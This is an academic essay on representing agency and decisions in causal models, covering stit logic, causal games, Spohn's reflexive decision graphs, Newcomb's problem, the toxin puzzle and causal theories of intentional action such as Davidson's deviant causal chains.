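Game theorists describe similar situations with a game form, which lists the players, their possible moves and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not the players' preferences. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) uses a related model called a concurrent game structure, in which the players' moves together determine the next state. Ann's and Ben's moves can't determine whether there is a storm, so game theorists commonly add a third player called Nature, who has moves but no preferences. Nature chooses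 between a storm and dry weather, and each of the eight combinations of moves then has exactly one outcome.

Nature's moves sometimes have to be more complicated. If Ann could run a machine that lowers the air pressure, the weather would depend on her move. Since Nature moves at the same time and can't respond to her choice, its move would have to specify the weather for each choice she could make, such as "a storm if she runs the machine and none if she does not". Such moves are like the states of the world in Heckerman and Shachter's theory, which specify what would happen under each act.

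Belnap grants that adding Nature can make the mathematics easier, but he doubts that it helps philosophy to represent what nobody controls as something Nature "sees to". His worry seems justified here. If we apply the two clauses to all three players, Nature sees to it that there is a storm in the same sense that Ann sees to it that the needle is low. Nature is supposed to differ from Ann in having no preferences, but a game form leaves out everyone's preferences, so it cannot represent this difference.

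### Decisions without equations

Causal games include preferences, and they represent chance without making it a player. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) defines them as causal graphs with chance, decision and utility variables. Chance variables have ordinary probabilities given their direct causes. Each decision or utility variable belongs to a player, who wants to maximise the expected total of her utilities. If an arrow runs from a variable to a decision, the player knows that variable's value when she decides.

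A decision variable has no equation until its player supplies a *decision rule*, a function from what she knows to a choice, which may be random. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. Choosing right gives an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gives 0.3, so the best rule is to choose right.

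Once all the players have supplied their rules, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model. A player's act therefore fills a gap in the model, whereas Pearl's do-operator replaces an equation that is already there. Dawid's regime indicator also had no equation or probability of its own, but nothing in his graph bears on which value it will take. In a causal game, the utilities do. (Wolfgang Spohn's reflexive models take another approach and give the decision causes of its own within the graph.)

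Because the rules come in at a separate step, an intervention can take place before or after that step. If somebody lowers the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 before the mouse adopts a rule, and the mouse knows about the change, it will go left and still have an expected utility of 0.7. If the change comes afterwards, the mouse will still go right, and its expected utility will fall to 0.3. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of a mouse that plays many rounds and learns from earlier ones. A "pre-policy" intervention changes every round, so the mouse can adapt to it. A "post-policy" intervention changes a single round after the mouse has finished learning.

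With several players, the difference can also affect people the intervention does not act on. Suppose Ann and Ben each earn a point if the logbook entry is correct, and they have settled on "low". This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own rule. If somebody then locks the needle at "high", Ben will write "high", which is correct, if he knows about the lock when he chooses his rule, but "low", which is wrong, if the lock goes on after he has chosen. The game has a second equilibrium in which both settle on "high", and the graph does not determine which one they will reach. A prediction about a pre-policy intervention may therefore need a further assumption about how players select an equilibrium.

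The person who moves the cheese or locks the needle is not a player. Kenton and colleagues say that a causal model must assume a procedure for measuring and setting its variables, and the outside experimenter is the person who carries out that procedure. Making her a player too would only raise the same problem again, as adding the hand to the barometer model did.

### Who counts as a player

A good deal about action can be represented in a model without players. In *A logic for instrumental obligation*, Yan and He (2025) use interventions in a causal model and a ranking of outcomes to define what somebody ought to do to achieve a goal. In their example, John wants to lose weight and can do more sport or take pills, but the pills have side effects, so he ought to do more sport. The model has variables for sport, pills, weight and side effects, but none for John. Setting "sport" to 1 would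 represent John deciding to run and a doctor forcing him to run in the same way. Belnap holds that an obligation is always an obligation to see to something, and in a logic with players, one can specify whose obligation it is.

A logic with players can also distinguish the experimenter who pushes the needle from the sleeper whose arm knocks it down. The experimenter has at least two cells and the sleeper has one. An agent with only one cell can't deliberatively see to anything, because the first clause would require φ to be true on every history through the moment and the second would require it to be false on at least one.

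But the modeller decides how many cells the sleeper has, and could give him two, one with the histories in which his arm falls and one with those in which it stays where it is. This breaks neither rule if those histories divide at that moment and independence holds. The sleeper then counts as seeing to it that the needle is low. Wolfl notes that the theory would even allow a genuinely random process to count as an agent. He does not think this refutes the theory, because Belnap, Perloff and Xu deliberately describe only the causal structure of agency and leave out intentions and reasons. He is less satisfied with their leaving open how agents carry out their choices, for instance whether a choice is a mental act that causes the body to move.

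Utilities help only a little in identifying agents, since a modeller can assign them to anything. Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. We could treat the rock as a player whose utility increases as the flow of water decreases, and its behaviour would be optimal. Kenton and colleagues criticise modellers for often assuming which variables are decisions, and propose inferring this from experiments instead.

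The model also doesn't specify what a player is made of. In the tree, "Ann" is only a label attached to a way of dividing up histories. The model would be the same if the label stood for Ann's brain, her whole body, or Ann together with a stick she uses to push the needle.

### When only one history is possible

In a deterministic world, only one history passes through each moment, so everybody always has exactly one cell and nobody ever deliberatively sees to anything. Belnap, Perloff and Xu accept this consequence. Wolfl quotes them as saying that the project "assumes the indeterminism of the causal order in which agency is embedded". Other work inherits the assumption, including Horty's *Agency and obligation* (1996), which bases its theory of what agents ought to do on Belnap and Perloff's account.

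Whether anyone has ever done anything then depends on physics. Even indeterminism does not guarantee that agents have choices. If the only thing undetermined in the universe is when a certain atom will decay, many histories are possible, but Ann may still have no choice about the needle.

One reply is that the tree should describe the world at the level of people rather than particles. Many exact physical states count as "Ann is standing by the barometer". Even if each has only one possible future, some may lead to a push and others not, so at the coarser level Ann has more than one possible future. *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (2024) argues that compatibilist libertarianism, which tries to reconcile free will with determinism, is consistent only as a version of classical compatibilism, the older view that free will does not require indeterminism. A further problem is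 that many exact physical states also count as "the sleeper is lying by the barometer", so a coarse description gives the sleeper's arm more than one possible future too, and we would still need to know which branches of the tree are choices.

Another reply takes the branches from a causal model. *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, tries to interpret the logic in this way and remarks that few people have studied how the two are related. Kerkhove and colleagues do something similar for game structures. Their example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant, which obey these equations:

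- The detector sends a signal if and only if there is an obstacle.
- The driver brakes if there is an obstacle and he is paying attention, and otherwise keeps driving.
- The assistant keeps driving if the driver does and there is no signal, and otherwise brakes.
- There is a collision if there is an obstacle and both the driver and the assistant keep driving.

Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. The equations then have only one solution, in which the detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. To turn this deterministic model into a branching game, Kerkhove and colleagues let each of the three agents take any value of its variable, regardless of its equation. The driver and the detector move first, which gives four possible states, and the assistant moves next, which gives eight.

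They prove that causes in the original model correspond to strategies in the game. Roughly, a group's actions caused an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, given that the other agents followed their equations. For example, if the detector had stayed silent, the assistant would have kept driving and the car would have hit the obstacle. The signal was therefore a cause of the car not colliding, and staying silent was a strategy that would have led to a collision.

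This allows choices in a deterministic model, but the moves that depart from the equations are interventions. The detector's equation requires a signal whenever there is an obstacle, so the detector can fail to signal an obstacle only if something replaces that equation. Belnap's histories are courses the world might really take from a given moment, whereas seven of the eight branches here show what would happen if the equations failed. A compatibilist might say that this is all we mean by "could have done otherwise", but we still can't use the player's moves to explain what an intervention is.

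The game also treats every value of an agent's variable as an available move, so the distracted driver has the option of braking even though he hasn't noticed the obstacle. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) separates "causal ability", the power to bring something about, from "epistemic ability", which some logicians represent by adding an operator for knowledge. The driver has the causal ability to brake, but he doesn't know that he has any reason to do so.

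Kerkhove and colleagues assume that somebody has already specified which variables belong to agents. Their list includes the detector, which only reports obstacles. It also includes the driver's braking but not his attention, which they assign to the environment, so the driver is partly agent and partly environment. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026), in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, show that simplifying a causal model and then building the game gives the same result as building the game first and then simplifying it. We can therefore change the level of detail without distorting the game, but we cannot tell from this result whether the driver's attention should have been on the list.

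## The agent's own decision as a node in the causal graph

In the car example, the driver's braking is a variable, but no variable represents his decision to brake. Causal games have the same gap, since a player's decision rule has no causes in the model. Yet people's decisions have causes, and they can have effects other than the actions they lead to. A friend may see from someone's face what she has decided before she acts. A variable for the decision can represent these causes and effects, but then the agent, who is still deciding, has to think of her decision as one more event in the world.

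### An action without causes or a probability

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) begins with models that leave out the process of deciding. Spohn defines a *decision graph* as a causal graph with action variables, which the agent controls directly, and occurrence variables, which she can influence only through her actions, if at all. The model contains the probabilities of other events given each action, but no probability for the action itself. No arrow can therefore lead into an action variable, because the model would then have to contain the action's probability given its causes.

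An onlooker's model can be different. Take again the person who pushes the barometer's needle whenever low pressure makes her knee ache. The onlooker's graph has arrows from the pressure to the knee and from the knee to the push, and each variable has a probability given its direct causes. When she considers whether to push, she performs Pearl's surgery on her own action, removing the arrow from the knee and the probability of the push. If h is her action and w a combination of values for the occurrence variables, the probability of w given that she does h is

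p_h(w) = ∏ p(a | pa(a)),

where the product runs over the occurrence variables only, a is the value of each variable and pa(a) the values of its direct causes. Pushing now tells her nothing about the weather. She chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all w of u(h, w) × p_h(w), where u measures how much she would like each result.

### Predicting one's own choice

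Spohn thinks that probabilities for an agent's own options would play no part in her choice among them. To choose, she needs to know how probable various results are given each action, and how much she would like them. She may also believe that she will do what she intends, but that belief comes from the intention and cannot help her form it.

The philosopher Isaac Levi argues for a similar conclusion in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), roughly as follows. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and somebody offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red.

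1. She should be willing to pay any price up to $10, because she can take the bet, order the wine she prefers anyway and collect the money.
2. If the price she would pay measures how strongly she believes that she will order red, she is certain of it.
3. If she is certain that she will order red, ordering white is not a serious possibility for her, so red is her only option.
4. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so principles of rational choice would never have any available option to rule out.

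Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have such probabilities while she deliberates. He allows that she could have them without contradiction as long as she did not use them to evaluate bets or other options, but he thinks they would then be useless.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that being willing to take the bet *and* order red is different from being willing to take the bet. If the diner doubts that she will order red, she may be wary of paying for a bet that at best returns her money. Levi replies that the offer gives her four options, since she can combine either wine with taking or refusing the bet. If she could not count on ordering red after choosing to, the wine would not be under her control and she would not be deliberating about it.

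Levi seems right about what the diner can do, but his reply also suggests that a bet is a poor way to measure her beliefs. She will pay $10 because she can make sure she wins, whatever she expected a moment earlier. One could therefore reject the second step and allow that she is still uncertain.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek finds it natural for someone deciding what to drink to assign probabilities to her own choices, because she is uncertain what she will order and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. She can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that a shot of petrol is less likely than either. Someone choosing between two jobs can think herself more likely to accept one of them when its salary goes up by $10,000, even while she is still deliberating. Hájek also finds it odd that a person's probabilities should vanish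 when she starts to deliberate and return when she stops, without her having learned anything.

He points out that the gaps would spread. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he cannot have one for her worrying. Decision graphs already have such gaps, since they contain the probability that she worries given each destination but no overall probability that she worries. That is enough for choosing a holiday, but harder to accept as a full account of his beliefs.

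Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, lets agents have beliefs about their own acts but denies that past evidence constrains those beliefs. The beliefs are so closely connected to the immediate causes of the acts that an agent can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. If a diner who has nearly always ordered white wine decides to order red, her decision gives her excellent evidence that she will. Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that this is effectively Levi's thesis, and that the disagreement depends on how people use terms such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

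### Treating a decision as an intervention

These questions matter most where an action is evidence for something it does not cause. In one of Spohn's examples, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. According to *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the option that is the best evidence for the outcomes they want, so it seems they should not smoke. According to *causal decision theory*, they should consider what their options would cause, so somebody who enjoys smoking should smoke.

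Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of this dispute is misplaced. Conditioning on an event, such as a person's smoking, can give a different result from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, explains this by adding a variable for an intervention, which has no causes in the graph and can fix whether the person smokes. Under the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption, two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we already have information about something they both affect. The intervention is therefore independent of the gene, even though smoking is not.

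Everybody can then follow the same rule of maximising expected utility given the option chosen. Those who think a decision is an intervention will smoke, and those who think the gene influences the decision may abstain. Schwarz compares an intervention to paying people in an experiment to take something that health-conscious people tend to take anyway. Taking it is no evidence that a paid participant cares about her health.

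But a person who knows about the gene has no obvious reason to think that her own decision resembles the payment. Stern describes a possible reply, that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the model. She should then choose as if she were intervening, even if she is confident that she is not. This reply preserves the advice of causal decision theory, but it defines a genuine choice partly as an intervention, so it cannot help explain interventions in terms of choices.

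Stern also finds two gaps in the argument. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Underweight babies do better on average if the mother smoked, because otherwise the cause is often a dangerous genetic condition. Smoking would explain the low weight, so her decision to smoke would be evidence against the genetic condition even if it were an intervention. The shared rule could therefore recommend smoking, although smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

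The other gap concerns uncertainty about chances. Suppose one weather forecaster puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai both at 80%, while another puts both at 40%. Each treats the two events as independent. Someone who thinks the forecasters equally likely to be right should put the chance of bad air at 60%, but if it rains in New Orleans she should raise it to about 67%, because the rain is evidence for the 80% forecast. She can do this even if she is certain that neither event affects the other and that they have no common cause. An agent's own choice could mislead her in the same way, by seeming to be evidence for one hypothesis about the chances over another.

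Stern's remedy is to require that every option have the same chance just before a genuine choice. The choice then cannot be evidence for one hypothesis about the chances over another. He does not claim to show that choices meet this requirement, and people plainly bring inclinations from their genes and upbringing to their decisions. The requirement resembles Menzies and Price's assumption that a free choice has no history, but it limits the chances instead of ignoring them.

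### Adding the decision

Spohn instead gives the action a cause. His *reflexive* decision graphs include decision variables as well as action and occurrence variables. The value of a decision variable is an entire decision situation, meaning the agent's beliefs and desires together with the intention they lead to. Each action has exactly one direct cause in the graph, a decision. A decision can cause several actions, come long before them, and have other effects, such as a change in the agent's expression.

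In Spohn's graphs, an action has only one decision behind it, because the graphs represent how things look to the agent when she decides. If she already expects to decide the matter again, he thinks she has not decided it yet. An observer can still say that someone who changes her mind made two real decisions, as in Spohn's example of a woman who firmly promises to marry and decides against it two weeks later.

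This matters in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers you $10,000 this evening if, by midnight, you intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the reward depends only on the scan, so you can collect it without drinking. But by noon the scan will be over, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

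Spohn argues that the answer depends on when you decide. If you decide only at noon, your decision causes the drinking but not the scan result, and you should not drink. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both. Suppose you would pay $500 to avoid the illness (Spohn gives no figure). If the scanner is reliable and you carry out your decision, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to drink is worth nothing.

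The proviso is the difficult part. Spohn says that being decided includes an intention to stick to the decision and a refusal to reconsider it, so at noon you simply pick up the glass and try to empty it. Anyone who thinks a rational person would reconsider at noon will want another decision variable there, but Spohn's graph has no room for one. His solution seems right for people who can bind themselves in this way, but the graph does not show that anyone can.

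### Why the arrow seems to run backwards

Spohn also wants the reflexive graph to agree with an ordinary decision graph, in which the decision does not appear. To get from one to the other, he removes the decision variable and keeps a trace of the connections that went through it:

1. If something caused the decision, draw an arrow from it to each of the decision's effects.
2. If the decision caused both an action and some other event, draw an arrow from the action to that event, even if the event came earlier.
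3. Delete every arrow that leads into the action.

In the toxin puzzle with an early decision, removing the decision from the graph leaves an arrow from drinking at noon to the scan the night before. The arrow appears because the decision is a common cause of both, not because drinking changes a scan that is already over.

When Spohn removes a common cause from a graph, he ordinarily draws a new arrow from its earlier effect to its later one. Here that arrow would run from the scan to the drinking, and the third step would delete it, leaving the two unconnected in the ordinary graph. If the scan came after the drinking, the arrow would run the other way and survive. Spohn argues that the timing of the scan should not make this difference, because the decision causes both events in either case.

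Removing the decision node from the causal graph also removes the probability of the action. In the reflexive model, which includes the node, the agent knows what decision situation she is in and can have beliefs about what she will do. The ordinary model omits the node and has no probabilities for the action she is deciding about, but it still contains everything relevant to choosing well. Spohn can therefore agree with Hájek that people have beliefs about what they will do and still hold, with Levi, that these beliefs play no part in the choice.

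### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

Suppose her predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. If your decision also causes her prediction, the expected values are:

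- **One box:** 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- **Both boxes:** 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. One-boxing comes out ahead as long as her accuracy is above 50.05%.

If your decision has no effect on the prediction, and the million is already in the opaque box with probability q, then taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both adds $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents a related argument for two-boxing. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever it contained, so it seems you should defer to your better-informed self and take both now.

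Both sides accept that nothing you do in front of the boxes can change the prediction, so they need another explanation of the predictor's success. In 1982, the philosopher Ellery Eells inferred that the prediction and your decision must have a common cause, some earlier and perhaps unknown factor. In his graph, this factor influences both, and your decision causes your action. But once you take into account what you know about your decision situation, your action gives you no further information about the earlier factor or the prediction. You should therefore take both boxes.

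Spohn's proposal is that the decision is itself the common cause.

| Graph | What connects the action and the prediction | Choice with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision graph | No connection | Both boxes |
| Eells's graph | An earlier factor that influences the prediction and the decision | Both boxes |
| Spohn's reflexive graph | The decision, which causes the prediction and the action | One box |

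Every arrow in Spohn's reflexive graph is an ordinary causal arrow pointing forward in time, so he considers himself a causal decision theorist. He still advises the person with the smoking gene to smoke, because the common cause in that case is the gene, which produces the desire to smoke. In a variant where the desire itself causes cancer by a route other than smoking, he holds that a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

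This variant exposes the weak point of his argument. Someone who already has the desire gains nothing by abstaining, since the desire has already caused the harm. A similar point applies to Eells's argument about self-knowledge. In Spohn's graph too, the action gives no further information about the prediction once the decision situation is known, and Spohn assumes that the agent knows it. He gets a different answer because he sets this knowledge aside when he calculates each option's value. The agent should take one box if she treats her decision as something she is still settling, but both if she treats it as a fact about herself that she has just discovered.

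### Deciding in front of the boxes

The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem you may first hear about the boxes when you are standing in front of them, long after the prediction. A decision you make then cannot have caused the prediction.

Spohn replies that you may start deliberating at that point and discover that you were committed to one box all along. He suggests that people can have commitments they have never thought about, just as they have beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. The predictor could have noticed your consistent rationality and inferred what you would do. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

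The comparison with belief makes it plausible that such commitments exist, but it gives less support to the idea that they are decisions. Suppose a woman in front of the boxes finds that she was committed to taking both. The opaque box is then probably empty, and resolving now to take only one box would not fill it. Spohn could say that she ought to have had a different commitment. That may be a fair criticism, but it gives her no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. If the decision variable represents a disposition she never chose, it can explain why the prediction was accurate even if she cannot now decide its value.

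### Bets on one's own causes

Even without a predictor, treating your action as uncaused can be a mistake. In an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which Kment discusses, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or leave it down, and either choice commits you to a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guaranteed that you would leave it down.

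| | The past guarantees that your arm stays down | The past does not guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| You leave it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Standard causal decision theory holds the past fixed while comparing the two actions. Raising your arm is $9 better in each column, so on this theory you should raise it. But if determinism is true, you cannot raise your arm in a world where the past guaranteed that it would stay down, so anyone who raises an arm is sure to lose $1 and anyone who doesn't is sure to win $1.

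Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should leave your arm down. He proposes that you evaluate each option twice, using evidential decision theory on the assumption that facts you cannot affect determine your action, and causal decision theory on the assumption that they do not. The option's overall value is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. His proposal gives the same verdict as ordinary causal decision theory on some versions of Newcomb's problem but not others.

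Spohn's additional variable does not seem to help with this bet, because yesterday's state of the universe is a cause of the decision, not an effect. When Spohn removes the decision from the graph, he also deletes the arrow from the past to the action. You would again compare raising your arm with leaving it down while holding the past fixed, and again conclude that you should raise it.

### What sets the decision

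The decision variable explains how an agent can fit her actions to her circumstances. Spohn gives the example of looking for his lost glasses. The best plan would be to search the office if they are in the office and the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. He can instead make his action depend on his own state of mind, which depends on what he has noticed. So any causal path from the location of the glasses to the search has to pass through his decision.

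It also explains how people can predict what they will do later. Someone who expects to be in a certain decision situation tomorrow can work out what it would be rational to do in it, just as she would for somebody else. Spohn observes that such a prediction is hard to distinguish from a conditional intention, because she leaves the decision to the beliefs and desires she will have then.

The current decision, by contrast, has a definite value in the reflexive model, and the agent is certain of it. A decision rule connects this value to her action by giving irrational actions a probability of zero. Maximising expected utility is enough for Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle. For longer sequences of decisions, Spohn says that he does not know the right rule and thinks that nobody does. Whatever the rule is, it determines which action is rational given her beliefs and desires, but not what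 those beliefs and desires are.

A decision may have causes of its own in the graph, in which case it takes whatever value those causes produce. But to compare deciding on one box with deciding on two, somebody has to intervene on the decision, just as somebody had to set the variable for the hand that pushed the needle. A similar question arises in functional decision theory about the agent's decision procedure. One could add another variable for the process that settles the decision, and then ask what sets that variable. Spohn himself remarks that when a model represents somebody reflecting, she cannot be reflecting on the whole of her reflective state.

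## What makes an event an intentional action

In Spohn's reflexive graphs, every action has exactly one direct cause, a decision. Many philosophers similarly define an action as a movement caused by the right mental states. This definition might distinguish an experimenter who pushes a barometer's needle from a sleeper whose arm falls on it. Pearl's do-operator represents both events the same way, and the logic of "seeing to it that" distinguishes them only if the modeller has given the sleeper no choices.

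### Beliefs and desires as causes

If a person's head moves, she may have moved it or somebody may have pushed it. If she did move it, she may have been agreeing with someone or shaking an insect off her ear, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what raising an arm involves beyond the arm's going up.

Donald Davidson answered in 1963 that the difference is what caused the movement. Somebody flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will turn it on. Her finger's movement is an action because that desire and belief caused it. If the movement also warns a burglar she doesn't know about, Davidson would say she has warned the burglar, though not intentionally, because one event can have many descriptions. To be an action, the event only has to be "intentional under some description", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy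 quotes him. The fall of the sleeper's arm isn't intentional under any description, so he hasn't acted.

Davidson's main argument for a causal account is that people often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one. Suppose the experimenter pushes the needle to test the instrument, and also knows that the noise will annoy a colleague she dislikes. She has two reasons to push, but she may be acting only on the first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought that only causation could account for the difference between having a reason and acting on it. On his view, the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers causal theories of this kind possibly the most widely accepted view of intentional action.

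### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself supplied the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand opens. The belief and desire that caused the movement are the same ones that would explain his letting go on purpose, but he never chose to let go, and he didn't do it intentionally.

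Philosophers call such a route from mind to movement a deviant causal chain. Davidson responded that beliefs and desires must cause an action in the right way, but he despaired of saying what the right way is. A theory of action should explain what it means for an agent to control a movement, rather than simply require such control.

One proposal is that an action is intentional only if events follow the agent's plan. This works well for events outside the body. Suppose a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise starts a stampede of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted the death and his shot caused it, but it did not happen as he planned, so it seems wrong to say that he killed his enemy intentionally. The climber is a harder case, because people rarely have plans about what happens between deciding to open a hand and the hand opening.

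A stricter proposal allows no intermediate steps, so the climber doesn't let go intentionally, because his nervousness is such a step. *Cost and Actual Causation* (2017) builds a condition of this kind into structural causal models. It treats an intentional action as an intention followed by a motion that the intention directly causes. Davidson's climber never forms an intention, but we can change the story so that he decides to let go in a minute, and the decision makes him so nervous that he lets go at once.

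Whether this second climber passes the test depends on which variables we include. In a graph with only the decision and the grip, his decision directly causes his grip to loosen. Adding a variable for his nervousness puts a step in between. But ordinary actions also have intermediate steps, because signals have to travel from the brain to the hand, and in a graph that includes those signals, no decision directly causes any movement. We would have to allow signals as intermediate steps but not nervousness, and the obvious reason is that people control their hands through those signals.

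Christopher Peacocke and others look instead at how closely the movement depends on the mental state. Someone who lets go on purpose would have opened her hand more slowly, or lifted only one finger, if she had intended to. The climber's hand would have slipped in much the same way whatever the details of his intention. This condition uses only causal dependence, and it correctly implies that the climber did not let go intentionally.

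It has more trouble with a neuroscientist who reads a paralysed man's intentions and stimulates his muscles to match. His movements depend on his intentions in every detail, but if the scientist decides each time whether to stimulate the muscles, she seems to be the one moving his arm. If a reliable implant did the stimulating, most people would probably say that he was moving it himself. The pattern of dependence could be the same in both cases, but the first involves another person's choice, so a condition that excluded the scientist and allowed the implant would have to mention agents.

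Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, draws on Harry Frankfurt's notion of guidance to argue that philosophers should stop trying to rescue the causal theory and start from control. In Frankfurt's example, a driver lets his car coast downhill. He does nothing because he is happy with its speed and direction, but he is ready to brake or steer if they change. He controls the car even though gravity, rather than any of his beliefs or desires, is moving it. The climber has no such control over his hand.

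Frankfurt saw that a guided movement is an action only if the agent guides it. A mechanism in a person's body widens her pupils in dim light and narrows them in bright light, but she does not control them. So we still need to know which mechanisms inside a person count as the person.

### A story with nobody in it

David Velleman thinks this problem affects the causal theory even when nothing deviant happens. In the theory, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. The person seems to be only the place where these events occur. Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. He finds himself replying more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had produced a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharper. His desires caused an intention and the intention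 caused his words, but he had no sense of taking part.

Jennifer Hornsby thinks the causal theory leaves the agent out of every action, whereas Velleman thinks it describes some behaviour correctly but not human action at its best. When somebody raises her arm, *she* makes it rise, and Hornsby thinks no account of events causing other events can include that fact.

Velleman tries to repair the theory by looking for a mental state that could play the agent's role. A person who deliberates considers her motives, judges which of them give her good reasons to act, and supports those. Velleman proposes that a desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this role by adding its force to whichever motives seem to provide the best reasons. She can disown her resentment, but she can't disown this desire in the same way, because she would be relying on it to ask whether she had reason to disown it.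 This desire played no part in the quarrel, which is why Velleman did not feel like the author of his words.

Velleman's account keeps the agent inside the causal order, and the desire he describes could be added to a causal graph as another variable. Hornsby objects to this because adding a mental state only adds another item to a story that leaves out the person. The climber case also remains a problem. The climber might want very much to do whatever he has most reason to do, see that he has most reason to let go, and find this so upsetting that his hand opens. Velleman would then have to require that the desire cause the movement in the right way.

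A cat that knocks a cup off a table does something that a falling branch does not, though the cat presumably has no desire to act in accordance with reasons. Velleman allows for lesser kinds of action and applies his account only to the full-blooded kind. That seems reasonable, but it means the original theory still has to explain the difference between the cat and the branch, and that theory still has the problem of deviant chains.

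### The agent as a basic kind of cause

Agent causation, an idea that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, treats the agent herself as a cause. Roderick Chisholm revived it in the 1960s. He held that agents, as well as events, cause events, and that an agent's causing something need not consist in any event inside her causing it. He compared such an agent to an unmoved mover. Timothy O'Connor, in *Agent causation*, prefers "not wholly moved movers". He argues that causation by agents and causation by events are two species of one primitive idea, which he calls causal production, and that agent causation is compatible with explaining actions by reasons.

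On this view, the opening of the climber's hand was not his action, because *he* did not cause it. That is the right answer, and it doesn't require a list of acceptable causal chains. But the theory doesn't explain what makes an agent the cause of an event, so we can't use it to work out the answer.

Chisholm considered the objection that an agent's causing a movement is no different from the movement's just happening. He replied that ordinary causation faces the same question, because it is also hard to say how one event's causing another differs from its merely preceding it. This is a good reply to someone who treats all causation as primitive. It is weaker against an interventionist, who can say that changing a cause is a way of changing its effect. That answer doesn't carry over to agents, because an agent is not a variable that we could set to another value. We could change the agent's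 decision, but then the decision would be the cause.

C. D. Broad raised a related objection about timing. If the experimenter pushed the needle at noon, something must explain why she pushed it then and not at eleven. She existed at both times, so the explanation seems to require a change in her, and a change is an event. A defender can say that her reasons explain the timing without causing the push. But she may have had several reasons at noon and acted on only one, so the defender still faces Davidson's challenge of saying which one without appealing to causation.

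We also could not tell by observing events whether agents cause movements or whether the same movements follow the same beliefs and desires by chance. O'Connor considers the worry that we could never know whether his theory describes much of what people do. In a formal model, agent causation would be an interpretation of a variable that has no equation, on which the missing equation means that the agent herself sets the value. This interpretation would not add an arrow or a probability to the model.

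### Testing for reasons by blocking effects

Formal accounts of intention usually take for granted that somebody has acted and address the narrower question of which effects she intended. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, gives the example of putting a coin in a coffee machine. This produces an espresso, but it also leaves the buyer with less money and uses water and electricity. A causal model can list all these effects without showing which ones the buyer intended.

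Compagno builds on G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and on Pearl's description of a variable as "listening" to its causes. He represents an action as an intervention, do(C), that also "listens" to some of its effects. For example, somebody who turned on a stove might not have done so if they had not wanted boiling water. The boiling water doesn't turn on the stove, so this doesn't mean that causation runs backwards.

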